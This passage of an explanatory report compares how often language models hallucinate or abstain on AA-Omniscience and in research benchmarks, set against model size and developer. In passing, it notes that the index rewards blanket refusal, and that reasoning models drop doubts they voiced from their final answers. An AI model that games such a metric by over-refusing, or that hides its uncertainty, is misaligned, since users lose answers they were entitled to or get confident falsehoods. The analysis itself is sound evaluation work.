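Part of the new version's question set is public, but the scores show no sign that developers trained on it. If they had, their models should do better on the public questions than on the private ones. The 86 models tested when version 1.1 launched scored an average of 0.2 index points higher on the private questions, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.991.

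### Similar accuracy, different error rates

The following table has six models from five developers. The first two rows are based only on figures in the text of Artificial Analysis's results page, which gives numbers for the top three models on each measure. Claude Fable 5.1 has an accuracy of 68% and an index of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon has an index of 54 and an error rate among misses of 11%, so its accuracy is about 59%.

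The other four rows depend at least partly on a third-party compilation dated November 7, 2026. Artificial Analysis confirms the error rates among misses for Gemini 4 Argon and for Command A+, a model from the Canadian company Cohere. The error rates among misses for Tencent's Hy4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 come only from the compilation, as do the accuracies of all four models. The compilation's 48% accuracy for Argon is consistent with the model's absence from the top three on the index, because with an error rate among misses of 4%, an accuracy much above 49% would have placed it there.

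| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct | Error rate among attempts | Error rate among misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 36% | 7% | 11% |
| Tencent Hy4 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 47% | 89% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 45% | 51% | 4% | 53% | 94% |
| Command A+ | 10% | 13% | 77% | 56% | 14% |

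Argon and Hy4 are two points apart in accuracy, but out of a hundred questions, Argon gives two wrong answers and Hy4 gives about 45. Readers could not infer this difference from accuracy alone. Hy4's figures are unconfirmed, but the gap would still be very large if they were off by ten points.

The two models may not know equally much. Argon probably knows more than its accuracy suggests, because it withheld or only partly gave half of its answers and would have got some of those right if it had been made to guess. Hy4 perhaps knows a little less than its 50% suggests, since it answered nearly everything and that figure includes its lucky guesses.

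Argon's results also give some evidence about its knowledge-awareness, if we assume that it answers whenever its confidence is above a fixed threshold. Suppose it would have got 10 of its 50 missing answers right if forced to respond. It would then have 58 correct and 42 wrong answers, which make 2,436 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. In 1,920 of those pairs, Argon gave the correct answer and withheld the wrong one, so it must have been more confident in the correct one. Its AUROC would therefore be at least 1,920/2,436, or 0.79. That minimum would be 0.66 if 20 of the missing answers would have been right, and 0.96 if none would have been.

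The same calculation reveals almost nothing about Hy4, which held back so few answers that the minimum is under 0.1, lower than any real model is likely to be. Hy4 might be unable to distinguish its good answers from its bad ones, or it might equally have excellent awareness and a threshold close to zero. A low error rate among misses at a decent accuracy is therefore fairly good evidence of awareness, but a high error rate is compatible with any amount of it.

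The top two rows are safer to compare because they are based on Artificial Analysis' own figures. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model on the benchmark, but when it doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer about 69% of the time. Per hundred questions, it gives nine more correct answers than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones. Which model is preferable depends on how heavily errors are penalized. If a correct answer earns one point, Fable 5.1 scores higher than Carbon only if a wrong answer loses less than about half a point.

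Google's two models also show that a model can have broad knowledge without a high error rate among misses. On the current version of the benchmark, they have the two lowest such rates of any models, and Carbon still answers well over half the questions correctly. At the end of 2025, broad knowledge and a high error rate among misses could have seemed linked, because the most accurate model, Gemini 3 Pro, guessed more often than GPT-5 or Grok 4. The benchmark results don't show what Google changed.

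### A low hallucination rate with mostly wrong answers

Command A+ has the third-lowest hallucination rate on the benchmark, at 14%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 has a rate of 94%, one of the largest gaps between any two models. Yet their answers are wrong almost equally often, 56% of the time for Command A+ and 53% for DeepSeek.

This is because Command A+ gets so few questions right. It answers about 23 of every hundred questions and gets only 10 right, while DeepSeek answers 96 and gets 45 right. On the index, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, the models are about three points apart, at roughly −3 and −6.

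Over thousands of questions, Command A+ would still give about a quarter as many wrong answers as DeepSeek. But readers will be badly misled if they take a 14% hallucination rate on a leaderboard to mean that 86% of the model's answers are true.

Command A+ may still have some ability to tell which questions it can answer correctly. It got 10 of its 23 answers right, so if it had picked those questions at random, it could have answered about 43% of the whole set correctly, close to DeepSeek's score. More likely, it could have answered far fewer correctly and picked out questions on which it had a better chance. Even so, 13 of its 23 answers were wrong, compared with only two of Argon's 50.

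In the current version of its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a separate weight of 5%. A model that declined every question would get full marks on the second component, which gives developers a reason to make their models abstain more.

### The correlations

A correlation coefficient summarizes how closely two quantities move together. It is +1 if they rise together in a perfectly straight line, −1 if one falls steadily as the other rises, and 0 if there is no straight-line relationship. A hand calculation on 32 rows of version 1.1 results, from the same third-party compilation, gave these values:

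- accuracy and error rate among misses: about +0.28
- accuracy and error rate among attempts: about −0.52

Models that know more therefore hallucinate slightly more on one definition and less on the other. The two coefficients are approximate because Artificial Analysis has not confirmed most of the 32 rows. The same calculation on just the six models in the table above gives similar values, +0.30 and −0.60, but six models chosen for their contrasts could easily have given different ones.

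Accuracy is part of the formula for the error rate among attempts, so the two would be somewhat negatively correlated even if knowing more had no effect on how often models guess. Pairing each of the six accuracies in the table with each of the six error rates among misses gives 36 hypothetical models in which accuracy and the tendency to guess are unrelated. Among them, the correlation between accuracy and the error rate among attempts is −0.65. The correlation among the six real models is no stronger, at −0.60, so it gives little support to the idea that knowledge prevents hallucination.

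For the 32 rows, the correlation that the algebra alone would produce depends on how widely their accuracies are spread. If accuracies of 10%, 25%, 40%, 55% and 70% are each combined with error rates among misses of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, the correlation is −0.81. If the accuracies are only 40%, 50% and 60%, it is −0.43. The observed −0.52 lies between the two, so the algebra could account for all of it, and there is no sign that knowledgeable models also tend to hold back their wrong answers.

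The positive correlation is too weak to support a firm conclusion. A coefficient of +0.28 means that accuracy accounts for about 8% of the variation in the error rate among misses. Even if the 32 rows were independent, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.08 to +0.57, which includes zero. In the table of six, removing Command A+ changes the correlation from +0.30 to −0.13.

Even if the correlation is real, differences in threshold alone could produce it, or differences in which questions each model misses. Fable 5.1 misses 32% of the questions and Command A+ misses 90%.

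The rows aren't independent either. Carbon and Argon both come from Google and probably share much of their training, so a decision by Google to make its models more cautious would show up as two data points. Some models also appear more than once, at different effort settings, which control how much reasoning a model does before it answers. Fable 5.1 has the two highest accuracy scores, 68% at its maximum setting and 67% at the one below. Claude Opus 5.5 ranks in the top three for accuracy at one setting and gets its place on the index at another, so the two figures combined would not describe any configuration that was tested.

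The effect of selection is harder to judge. The 32 rows are fewer than half of the models that Artificial Analysis had tested when version 1.1 launched. If whoever compiled them favored well-known or high-scoring models, the range of accuracies would be too narrow, which would weaken any correlation with the error rate among attempts. Adding small models with low accuracy could push the other correlation either way, depending on whether they behaved like Command A+ or like gpt-oss-20b, which answered almost every question on SimpleQA.

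Each model's performance also varies considerably by subject, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show. At launch, Grok 4 Fast ranked sixteenth on the index overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics, and no model led in all six fields. A model may know enough about one subject to answer well but keep guessing in another. All the questions are in English, and many rely on American or British sources, so the results might be different for models trained mainly on other languages.

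Comparisons between developers have a more basic weakness, because companies differ in training data, model size and how they reward abstention all at once. Hy4 and Argon differ in all three, and it is impossible to tell from their scores how much each one matters.

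## Large and small models from the same developer

Models from a single company make a cleaner comparison because they presumably share much of their training data, and because the same people decide how strongly to reward admitting ignorance. On AA-Omniscience, the error rate among misses rises with accuracy in Anthropic's current range, falls in OpenAI's GPT-6 range, and stays near 90% throughout GPT-5.6, OpenAI's previous range. If knowing more made models guess less, or guess more, the rate should move in the same direction in every company's range.

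Many of the rates in this section come from the same third-party compilation as the correlations above. Artificial Analysis has not confirmed all of them, but readers can check several of the important ones against its own pages.

### Anthropic's larger models guess more often

Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Haiku 5.5 as a small model for high-volume work, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a faster, cheaper complement to Claude Opus 5.5. Fable is a separate, more expensive class. The table gives version 1.1 results. The accuracies of Haiku and Sonnet were calculated from their two error rates, so they could be off by about a point. The accuracy of Opus was calculated from its error rate among misses and the index of 48 that Artificial Analysis reports for it.

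| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct | Error rate among attempts | Error rate among misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35% | 22% | 43% | 39% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 51% | 21% | 28% | 29% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 18% | 21% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% | 69% |

Fable and Haiku each give 22 wrong answers per hundred questions, but they rank in opposite order on the last two columns, and both rankings are correct. The last column shows how often a model answers wrongly when it doesn't have the right answer. Fable does so on 22 of 32 such questions and Haiku on 22 of 65, so Fable's rate is about twice as high. The column before it shows the share of attempted answers that are wrong, which is 22 of 90 for Fable and 22 of 57 for Haiku, so any particular answer from Fable is less likely to be false. The overall error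 rate barely distinguishes the two models, and across the whole range it varies only between 17% and 22% while accuracy nearly doubles.

Fable's higher error rate among misses could also arise because the two models miss different questions. Suppose that Fable can answer every question Haiku can, so that its 32 misses are all among Haiku's 65. For Haiku to guess as readily as Fable on those 32 questions, all 22 of its wrong answers would have to fall there, with none on the 33 questions that only Fable can answer. That is very unlikely, because those 33 are probably the easier ones, on topics familiar enough for a small model to attempt an answer. The difference in questions may explain part of the gap, but Fable does seem to guess more readily.

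The difference between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 looks especially like a difference in their threshold for answering. Per hundred questions, Fable gives about three more correct answers and five more wrong ones. Fewer than half of its extra answers are therefore right, compared with 79% of all Opus's answers. OpenAI's o3 differed from o1 in much the same way on PersonQA. But the differences between the two Claude models are small enough for rounding to matter, and the models may also differ in which facts they know.

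Anthropic's small models were already more cautious than its large ones in 2025, when the error rate among misses was 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus. Haiku 5.5 correctly answers more than twice the share of questions that its predecessor did, on a harder version of the benchmark, but its error rate among misses is only eight percentage points higher. So Haiku learned many more facts without starting to guess at nearly everything.

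Anthropic's tests suggest that the largest models' readiness to guess depends on the questions. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reproduces results from the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model of the same class as Fable. On a set called 100Q-Hard, Mythos Preview answered 60.1% of questions correctly, was unsure on 12.9%, and answered the other 27% wrong. It therefore gave wrong answers to 68% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, almost the same as Fable's rate on AA-Omniscience. But on ECLeKTic, a Google test in 12 languages, Mythos Preview had the lowest share of wrong answers of the models tested, at 12.1%, because it often said it was unsure. ECLeKTic draws its questions from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language, which perhaps makes them easier to recognize as obscure.

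### OpenAI's smaller models keep answering

OpenAI's current model names indicate size less clearly than "mini" and "nano". In the GPT-5.6 range, Sol is the main model, and OpenAI calls Terra and Luna "smaller models". GPT-6 added a flagship, Astra, above Sol.

In the GPT-6 range, the error rate among misses is 79% for Luna, 61% for Sol and 50% for Astra. Accuracy rises in the same order, so the error rate among attempts must also fall from Luna to Astra. Unlike in Anthropic's range, the more knowledgeable model has a lower hallucination rate however the rate is calculated.

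Luna and Haiku 5.5 are both the small, cheap models in their ranges, but they behave very differently when they don't know an answer. If Luna answered 35% of the questions correctly, as Haiku does, it would give about 51 wrong answers per hundred questions, compared with Haiku's 22, and 59% of its attempts would be wrong, compared with Haiku's 39%. Luna's actual accuracy may be higher or lower, so the comparison only shows how many more errors its greater readiness to answer would cause at Haiku's level of knowledge.

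All three GPT-5.6 models give wrong answers to roughly 90% of the questions they don't answer correctly. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is from version 1 of the benchmark and Terra's 89% is from version 1.1, so a difference of a few points between them would mean little. The version change probably doesn't affect the overall pattern, since removing easy questions has little effect on this rate. As a rough check, Artificial Analysis's September 2026 results on version 1 imply a rate of about 73% for Fable 5.1, compared with 69% on version 1.1.

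If accuracy rises with size in this range, the larger models will still get a smaller share of their attempted answers wrong, but only because they know the right answer more often.

OpenAI reports that Terra and Luna both outperform Claude Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional workflows in 55 fields, at around one-sixteenth of the cost. A small model can evidently carry out tasks well and still answer most of the factual questions it should decline.

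Evidence outside the compilation also supports the low rate for Astra. In September, Astra had an index of 44 on version 1, and its accuracy was no higher than the third-best result, 65%. It therefore gave wrong answers on at most about 21% of all questions and 60% of misses. GPT-5.5, an earlier flagship, had an accuracy of 57% and an index of 20 in the April results from Artificial Analysis, so it gave wrong answers on 37% of all questions and 86% of misses. The benchmark's grader changed between those dates, but that is unlikely to account for a fall of more than 20 points in the rate among misses.

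OpenAI's earlier models are the best reason not to infer a general rule about size from the GPT-6 results. In GPT-6, the small model guesses most. But in the GPT-5 range of August 2025, the largest model had an error rate among misses of 89% on SimpleQA, while the mini and nano versions had rates of 33% and 35%. The two sets of results come from different tests, which could shift the rates, but a reversal this large suggests that OpenAI trained its small models differently. Small size alone does not determine how often a model guesses. MiniCPM5-1B, an open model of about one billion parameters from another developer, had the lowest error rate among misses in the September results, at 1%.

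### Gemini 3 Pro and its successor

Comparing two versions of a model can show what happens to hallucination when accuracy hardly changes. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had accuracies of 56% and 55% in the March 2026 results from Artificial Analysis. The first row of the table uses Gemini 3 Pro's launch results, in which its accuracy was slightly lower. The second row combines Gemini 3.1 Pro's March accuracy with its April index of 33. Both rows are from version 1.

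| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct | Error rate among attempts | Error rate among misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 41% | 6% | 44% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 23% | 29% | 49% |

The newer model gives about half as many wrong answers. A later change in the grading can't have produced most of that difference, because the April results included both models. In those results, Gemini 3 Pro still had 56% accuracy but was not among the top three on the index, where the third-highest score was 20. So it must still have answered at least 36% of the questions wrongly, or about four-fifths of those it didn't answer correctly.

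The news article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* makes the earlier hallucination rate look even worse than it was by misdefining it. It gives Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, and defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all answers. That definition can't be right, because the two figures would add up to 142%. The 88% is wrong answers divided by all the questions the model didn't answer correctly.

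Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to answer or only partly answered 17 more questions per hundred than Gemini 3 Pro did at launch. Its accuracy was almost unchanged, whereas dropping 17 of the older model's 94 attempts at random would have lost about ten correct answers. The newer model therefore seems to have withheld mainly answers that would have been wrong.

As with o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, that doesn't require better knowledge-awareness. Gemini 3 Pro may already have had low confidence in many of its wrong answers but given them anyway. If so, a higher confidence threshold for answering would have been nearly enough.

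Google has said little about how it achieved the improvement. According to *Gemini Takes the Lead*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro refers readers to the one for Gemini 3 Pro. The article says training included reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on multi-step reasoning, problem solving and theorem proving, but none of these tasks is specifically about abstention. Longer reasoning is an unlikely explanation, because the new model used roughly as many tokens (pieces of text) as the old one to complete the whole Intelligence Index, which includes AA-Omniscience.

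The trend continued with Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, which had rates of 11% and 4% on version 1.1. That difference is very small compared with the change since Gemini 3 Pro. For Google's models, generation has mattered far more than position in the range.

### Other new versions

OpenAI's Terra models changed even more sharply. On version 1.1, GPT-5.6 Terra gave wrong answers to 89% of the questions it did not get right, compared with 35% for GPT-6.1 Terra. The newer model also got more questions right, so it must have given at least 60% fewer wrong answers in total.

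A higher threshold can't explain all of this, because it would not have raised accuracy. GPT-6.1 Terra must also know more, or be better at retrieving what it knows. The scores don't show how OpenAI achieved either change, and the two Terra models may differ in size despite their shared name.

The earlier change from o4-mini to gpt-5-thinking-mini was similar, with a fall from 99% to 33% on SimpleQA. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, which again answered almost every question, followed by the more cautious GPT-6.1 Terra. A developer that has produced a cautious small model can therefore still release a less cautious one in the next generation. A company that relies on a small model to decline questions it can't answer would be wise to test each new version before switching.

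Several of Anthropic's recent updates have gone the other way. Claude Opus 5 gained seven points over Opus 4.8 on AA-Omniscience, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, but it also answered more often when uncertain. Its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%, so Opus 4.8's must have been about 36%. If the seven points are on the index and Opus 4.8 answered half the questions correctly, Opus 5 would give about nine more correct answers per hundred questions and two more wrong ones. Its error rate among attempted answers would stay at around 26%, despite the higher hallucination rate.

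Anthropic reports a similar result for Sonnet 5.5, which gave more right answers than Sonnet 5 and slightly more wrong ones. When Anthropic subtracted wrong answers from right ones, Sonnet 5.5 scored higher than Sonnet 5 but lower than the other Claude models in the comparison.

Claude Mythos 5.1 is a less favorable case. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score, Anthropic's equivalent of the index, was slightly lower than that of Mythos 5, but the difference was within the margin of error. Allowing for that margin, at most about half of the additional answers were correct. The lower abstention rate does not show what Anthropic did in training to cause it.

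Both correct and wrong answers probably increased in all three Anthropic updates, but Opus 5 gained far more correct answers per additional wrong answer than Mythos 5.1 did. Both of these updates would look worse on the error rate among misses. An index that weighs right and wrong answers equally distinguishes between them, although a user for whom a false answer is very harmful might prefer the older model in either case.

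### Effort settings and fallback models

Two models being compared may have been run at different effort settings, though near the top of the effort scale the setting has made little difference. On version 1, GPT-6 Astra had an index of 44 at "high" and 43 at the more intensive "xhigh", and GPT-5.5's accuracy was 56% at "high" and 57% at "xhigh". These results don't show the effect of lower settings, which users of small models may well choose to save money.

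Other models may have written some of the AA-Omniscience answers credited to Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Fable has the same parameters as Mythos 5.1 but stricter safeguards. When a classifier, an automatic filter, detects a potentially dangerous request, it can pass the conversation to a less capable model. In a safety test of this system, Anthropic used Opus 4.8 as the substitute for blocked cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 for those about biology and AI research. Artificial Analysis lists Fable 5.1 with its "default fallback", and AA-Omniscience includes questions on health, science and software, some of which might trigger the classifier.

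This probably doesn't explain Fable's high error rate among misses. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 had rates of about 36% and 50%, well below Fable's, so their answers would have lowered Fable's rate unless they behaved very differently on the questions that triggered the filters.

Fallbacks could lower Fable's accuracy, and the two published scores for this model differ considerably. Anthropic gives Mythos 5.1 a net score of 0.57 on the public questions, equivalent to an index of 57, while Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.1 an index of 43 on version 1 that month. In a hundred questions, replacing one correct answer with a wrong one lowers the index by two points, so fallbacks alone could explain the 14-point gap only if they did this to at least seven answers in every hundred, which seems too many. Anthropic also ran its own test and used three grades, with none for partly correct answers. Whatever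 the main cause, net scores from a developer's system card shouldn't appear in the same table as those from Artificial Analysis.

### Smaller does not mean distilled

A developer can train a small model directly on ordinary data or by distillation, in which the small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. A distilled model might pick up the larger model's habit of answering without picking up all its facts. But a lower price or the word "small" doesn't show which method the developer used, so distillation may not explain the behavior of mini models.

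Anthropic's description of Haiku 5.5's training data mentions "synthetic data generated by other models", which could include the outputs of a larger Claude. But the descriptions for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 contain the same phrase, and Anthropic doesn't specify in them which models produced the data or whether any of it taught factual answers or abstention. The phrase therefore can't explain why Haiku is more cautious than Fable. Similarly, OpenAI's description of Terra and Luna as smaller models doesn't show that they inherited their guessing from Sol.

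A cheaper model sometimes knows almost as much as a more expensive one from the same developer. In the March results, Google's cheaper Gemini 3 Flash had an accuracy of 54%, two points below Gemini 3 Pro. On Anthropic's 100Q-Hard questions, Sonnet 4.6 answered 39.2% correctly and Opus 4.6 41%. With gaps this narrow, any difference in how often the two models hallucinate would be very weak evidence about the effect of knowledge.

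## Size comparisons within open and research model families

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of the models in the previous section, but researchers know the parameter counts of open models and of models their own laboratories trained for study. Some researchers have compared models that differ in little except size, and some have measured the models' confidence directly.

Post-training is the hardest thing to hold constant. A developer first trains a base model to predict text, then post-trains it to follow instructions and act as an assistant. Post-training largely determines what the model does when it doesn't know an answer. If a developer post-trained its large and small models differently, a difference in how often they abstain may have little to do with size.

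### Predicting which questions a model can answer

The best evidence that larger models are more aware of what they know comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), which was published before chatbots were in wide use. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues tested four Anthropic models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. They used base models for nearly all of the work, so differences in post-training can't explain the results.

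In one experiment, models answered questions and then judged each of their own answers as "True" or "False". The probability a model gave to "True" served as its confidence. The tasks included trivia, arithmetic and short computer programs. In almost all cases, larger models were better at judging their own answers. Keeping only the answers that a model had rated more likely true than false raised accuracy, and raised it more for larger models.

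The larger models were better at judging their own answers, even though those answers were harder to judge. Models of every size sorted right answers from wrong ones more easily when the answers came from small models, presumably because small models make cruder mistakes. This fits the idea that a knowledgeable model's errors tend to be near misses.

In another experiment, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, before proposing any answer, whether they would get a question right. Each model first answered every question in a trivia set 30 times. If 20 answers were right and 10 wrong, the training data included 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". The team added an extra output to the model and trained it on these labels to estimate the probability that the model knew the answer. For the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established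 in 2013?", the largest model's estimate was 18%. It rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

On new trivia questions, the largest model's estimates had an AUROC of 0.86. The researchers also took models trained only on trivia and tested them on three other kinds of task. AUROC generally increased with model size on all three, but for the largest model it was much higher on arithmetic (0.93) than on Python programming (0.69) or supplying the last word of a passage (0.61).

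A larger model might be better at estimating whether it can answer a question only because it is better at judging which questions are hard for everyone. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text, using only questions that one model had answered correctly and the other had not. Model A's average estimate was 46% on the questions only it got right and 41% on those only model B got right. Model B's averages were 48% on its own questions and 41% on A's. Each model's estimates therefore reflected its own gaps, but only slightly. Recognizing hard questions still helps a model decide when to abstain, but it doesn't help when the model's training left out an easy fact.

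These experiments measured awareness but not the answering threshold, because the models never had to choose between answering and abstaining. The closest test was a multiple-choice one in which "none of the above" replaced the last option. Accuracy fell sharply, and even the largest model picked the new option too rarely. So a model can have informative confidence and still choose one of the other listed answers too often.

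Kadavath and colleagues also briefly examined models post-trained with human feedback. These models seemed badly calibrated, but making all their probabilities less extreme with a single fixed adjustment corrected most of the problem on three tests. Post-training had apparently exaggerated the models' confidence while leaving it informative about which answers were correct. The researchers warned that more intensive training might harm calibration in ways that no such adjustment could fix.

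A year later, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) found a similar trend in a test of whether models recognize unanswerable questions. It scored models by F1, which combines the share of unanswerable questions a model flags with the share of its flags that are right. Scores rose with size under all three ways of presenting the questions, but Vicuna-13B, an instruction-tuned model, beat LLaMA-65B, a base model five times as large. F1 can change as easily with a model's willingness to say it doesn't know as with its ability to recognize unanswerable questions, so Vicuna may just have been more willing to say so.

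### Wrong answers in place of non-answers

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) seems to contradict this optimistic picture. The researchers tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, the newest from 2023, on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and rearranging information. They used 15 prompt wordings for each task and classified each response as correct, incorrect or avoidant.

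They then calculated the share of incorrect responses among those that were either incorrect or avoidant. They call this share "ultracrepidarianism", a word for giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about. Among base models, it rose greatly with the amount of computation used in training. Larger models gave more correct answers but no fewer wrong ones, because they also avoided fewer questions.

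Post-training had a similar effect. Zhou and colleagues could compare base and post-trained versions with the same pretraining for six BLOOM models and three LLaMA models. Across the families, post-trained models avoided far fewer questions and gave many more wrong answers. GPT-4 avoided almost no questions.

However, most of the avoidance in base models was a failure to produce an answer rather than caution. A base model continues whatever text it receives, and a small one often produces something that nobody could read as an answer. When a larger base model names the wrong city where a smaller one rambles, it has become better at producing answers, but its awareness may not have changed. The trend among base models is therefore poor evidence about awareness or the threshold.

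The results for post-trained models have more to do with the confidence threshold for answering. Developers at the time wanted assistants that were never evasive, and their training often penalized answers that sounded uncertain. Avoidance declined overall after post-training. Admissions of ignorance made up a larger share of what remained, but not consistently, and not enough to offset the decline. Avoidance also rarely increased with question difficulty, although it should if a model abstains when its confidence is low. That could mean the models couldn't recognize hard questions, or that their thresholds were so low that they gave even very doubtful answers.

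The findings of Kadavath and Zhou are therefore compatible. A large model's confidence can separate its right answers from its wrong ones better than a small model's, while post-training makes it answer almost everything anyway. Zhou's tasks also test factual memory only in part, since some, such as adding two 100-digit numbers, test arithmetic instead.

### Questions that nobody could answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 newer models on over 35,000 questions that have no definite answer as asked. One question asks how much medicine to give a dog prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram, without stating her weight. Others rest on a false assumption, ask for an opinion, or concern events after the model's training. The main measure was recall, the share of such questions on which the model abstained, asked for clarification or pointed out the problem.

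Kirichenko and colleagues concluded that size has almost no effect on abstention. Recall was 66% for Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct with 8 billion parameters, 64% with 70 billion and 68% with 405 billion. But their full results include other versions of the two smaller models, and some of these don't fit that conclusion. The developers of Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe, applied it to the same Llama 3.1 base models at both sizes and saved a version after each stage.

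| Version of Llama 3.1 | Recall, 8B | Recall, 70B | Accuracy, 8B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44% | 49% | 42% | 50% |
| Meta's Instruct | 66% | 64% | 70% | 74% |
| Tülu 3 after training on example answers | 43% | 57% | 65% | 70% |
| Tülu 3 after training on preferences | 53% | 67% | 74% | 79% |
| Tülu 3 after reinforcement learning | 51% | 66% | 75% | 79% |

At every stage of Tülu 3, the larger model abstained on 14 or 15 more of every hundred unanswerable questions than the smaller one. With Meta's post-training, the larger model did slightly worse. Accuracy on answerable questions does not reflect this difference, since it rose by four or five points with size under both recipes. The Tülu rows are the best-controlled comparison here because the two sizes share a pretraining family and a post-training recipe. They suggest that size can help a good deal under the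 right recipe.

However, Tülu's training data include part of CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model shouldn't simply carry out, and AbstentionBench uses other questions from the same collection. The 70B model may have learned more from those examples than the 8B model did. That would still be a benefit of size, but it would show that larger models learn more from examples of when to abstain, not that they recognize unanswerable questions without such examples. The automatic judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time, which adds some noise, but probably too little to create a 15-point gap at every stage.

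Recall also depends on a model's threshold for abstaining. Most models had a precision near 100% on most datasets, meaning they were nearly always right when they abstained. Adding instructions on when to abstain raised recall without much loss of precision, so the models had been answering some questions that they could recognize as unanswerable.

Training models to reason had a larger effect than size. It raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 78% to 81% but cut its recall from 66% to 46%. For Qwen 2.5 32B, accuracy rose from 75% to 80% and recall fell from 71% to 43%. The models often expressed doubts in their reasoning that they left out of the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem can be solved, but don't abstain when it can't. Both results suggest that the cause is the threshold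 for answering, since the models seem to have kept at least some awareness of what they can't answer.

AbstentionBench includes questions that omit information needed for an answer, such as a dog's weight, which a model couldn't supply however many facts it knew. The benchmark is therefore better evidence about how size affects abstention in general than about closed-book hallucination. Its questions about recently changed facts are the closest to ordinary factual questions, and models with higher accuracy tended to abstain less on them.

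### Things that do not exist

Asking about invented things comes closer to testing for factual hallucination, because no model can know more about them than another. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) split up the names of real things and recombined the pieces into over 60,000 new names, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and a holiday called "Octave of Florian". They kept only names that never appeared in more than two trillion tokens of text. They asked models whether each thing exists, what it means, and when and where it originated.

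Any response that treats the invention as real counts as a hallucination. There are no correct facts to supply, so the overall error rate equals the error rate among misses. The table gives this rate as a percentage for each kind of question. "Terms" are technical expressions, and "names" are mostly events and works. The last column is the average of the other eight.

| Model | Terms: exists? | Terms: meaning | Terms: date | Terms: place | Names: exists? | Names: meaning | Names: date | Names: place | Average |
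|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 17 | 23 | 13 | 9 | 14 | 31 | 32 | 33 | 21 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 4 | 9 | 10 | 6 | 8 | 24 | 21 | 25 | 13 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 16 | 12 | 19 | 9 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 16 | 7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 4 | 14 | 7 | 14 | 8 | 24 | 33 | 43 | 18 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14 | 26 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 11 | 51 | 6 | 22 | 8 | 24 | 16 | 36 | 22 |

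In the Qwen family, the average rate falls by two-thirds from the smallest model to the 14B model, then more than doubles at 32B. When asked where an invented event took place, the 32B model answered 43% of the time, more often than the 1.7B model. Llama's average also more than doubles between 8B and 70B.

When asked directly whether something exists, Llama 70B did about as well as Llama 8B, with average rates of 9% and 11%. On the other six kinds of question, which take the thing's existence for granted, the rate rose from 7% for Llama 8B to 26% for Llama 70B. From Qwen 14B to Qwen 32B, it rose from 3% to 6% on the direct questions and from 8% to 22% on the others. If the larger models had become worse at recognizing unfamiliar names, they should have done more clearly worse on the direct questions. It seems more likely that they were more willing to accept what a question assumed, which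 is closer to a lower threshold than to poorer awareness.

Jung and Gonen also asked eight models about common real things, to check whether models that abstain on invented things are cautious about everything. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B, which were among the best at declining invented names, also declined more of the real ones. Some of Llama 8B's good result is therefore due to general caution. Qwen 32B and Llama 70B were not among the eight, so it is unclear how much of their higher rates comes from being less cautious overall.

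Jung and Gonen also did not hold post-training constant. They tested the instruction-trained versions that the developers released, and a developer may well post-train its largest model differently from the rest. With only five Qwen models and two Llama models, the rise at the largest size in each family could reflect one decision at each company. Hallucination rates differed even more between developers. On the full benchmark, Gemma 3 12B hallucinated on 73% of questions and the somewhat smaller Llama 3.1 8B on 7%.

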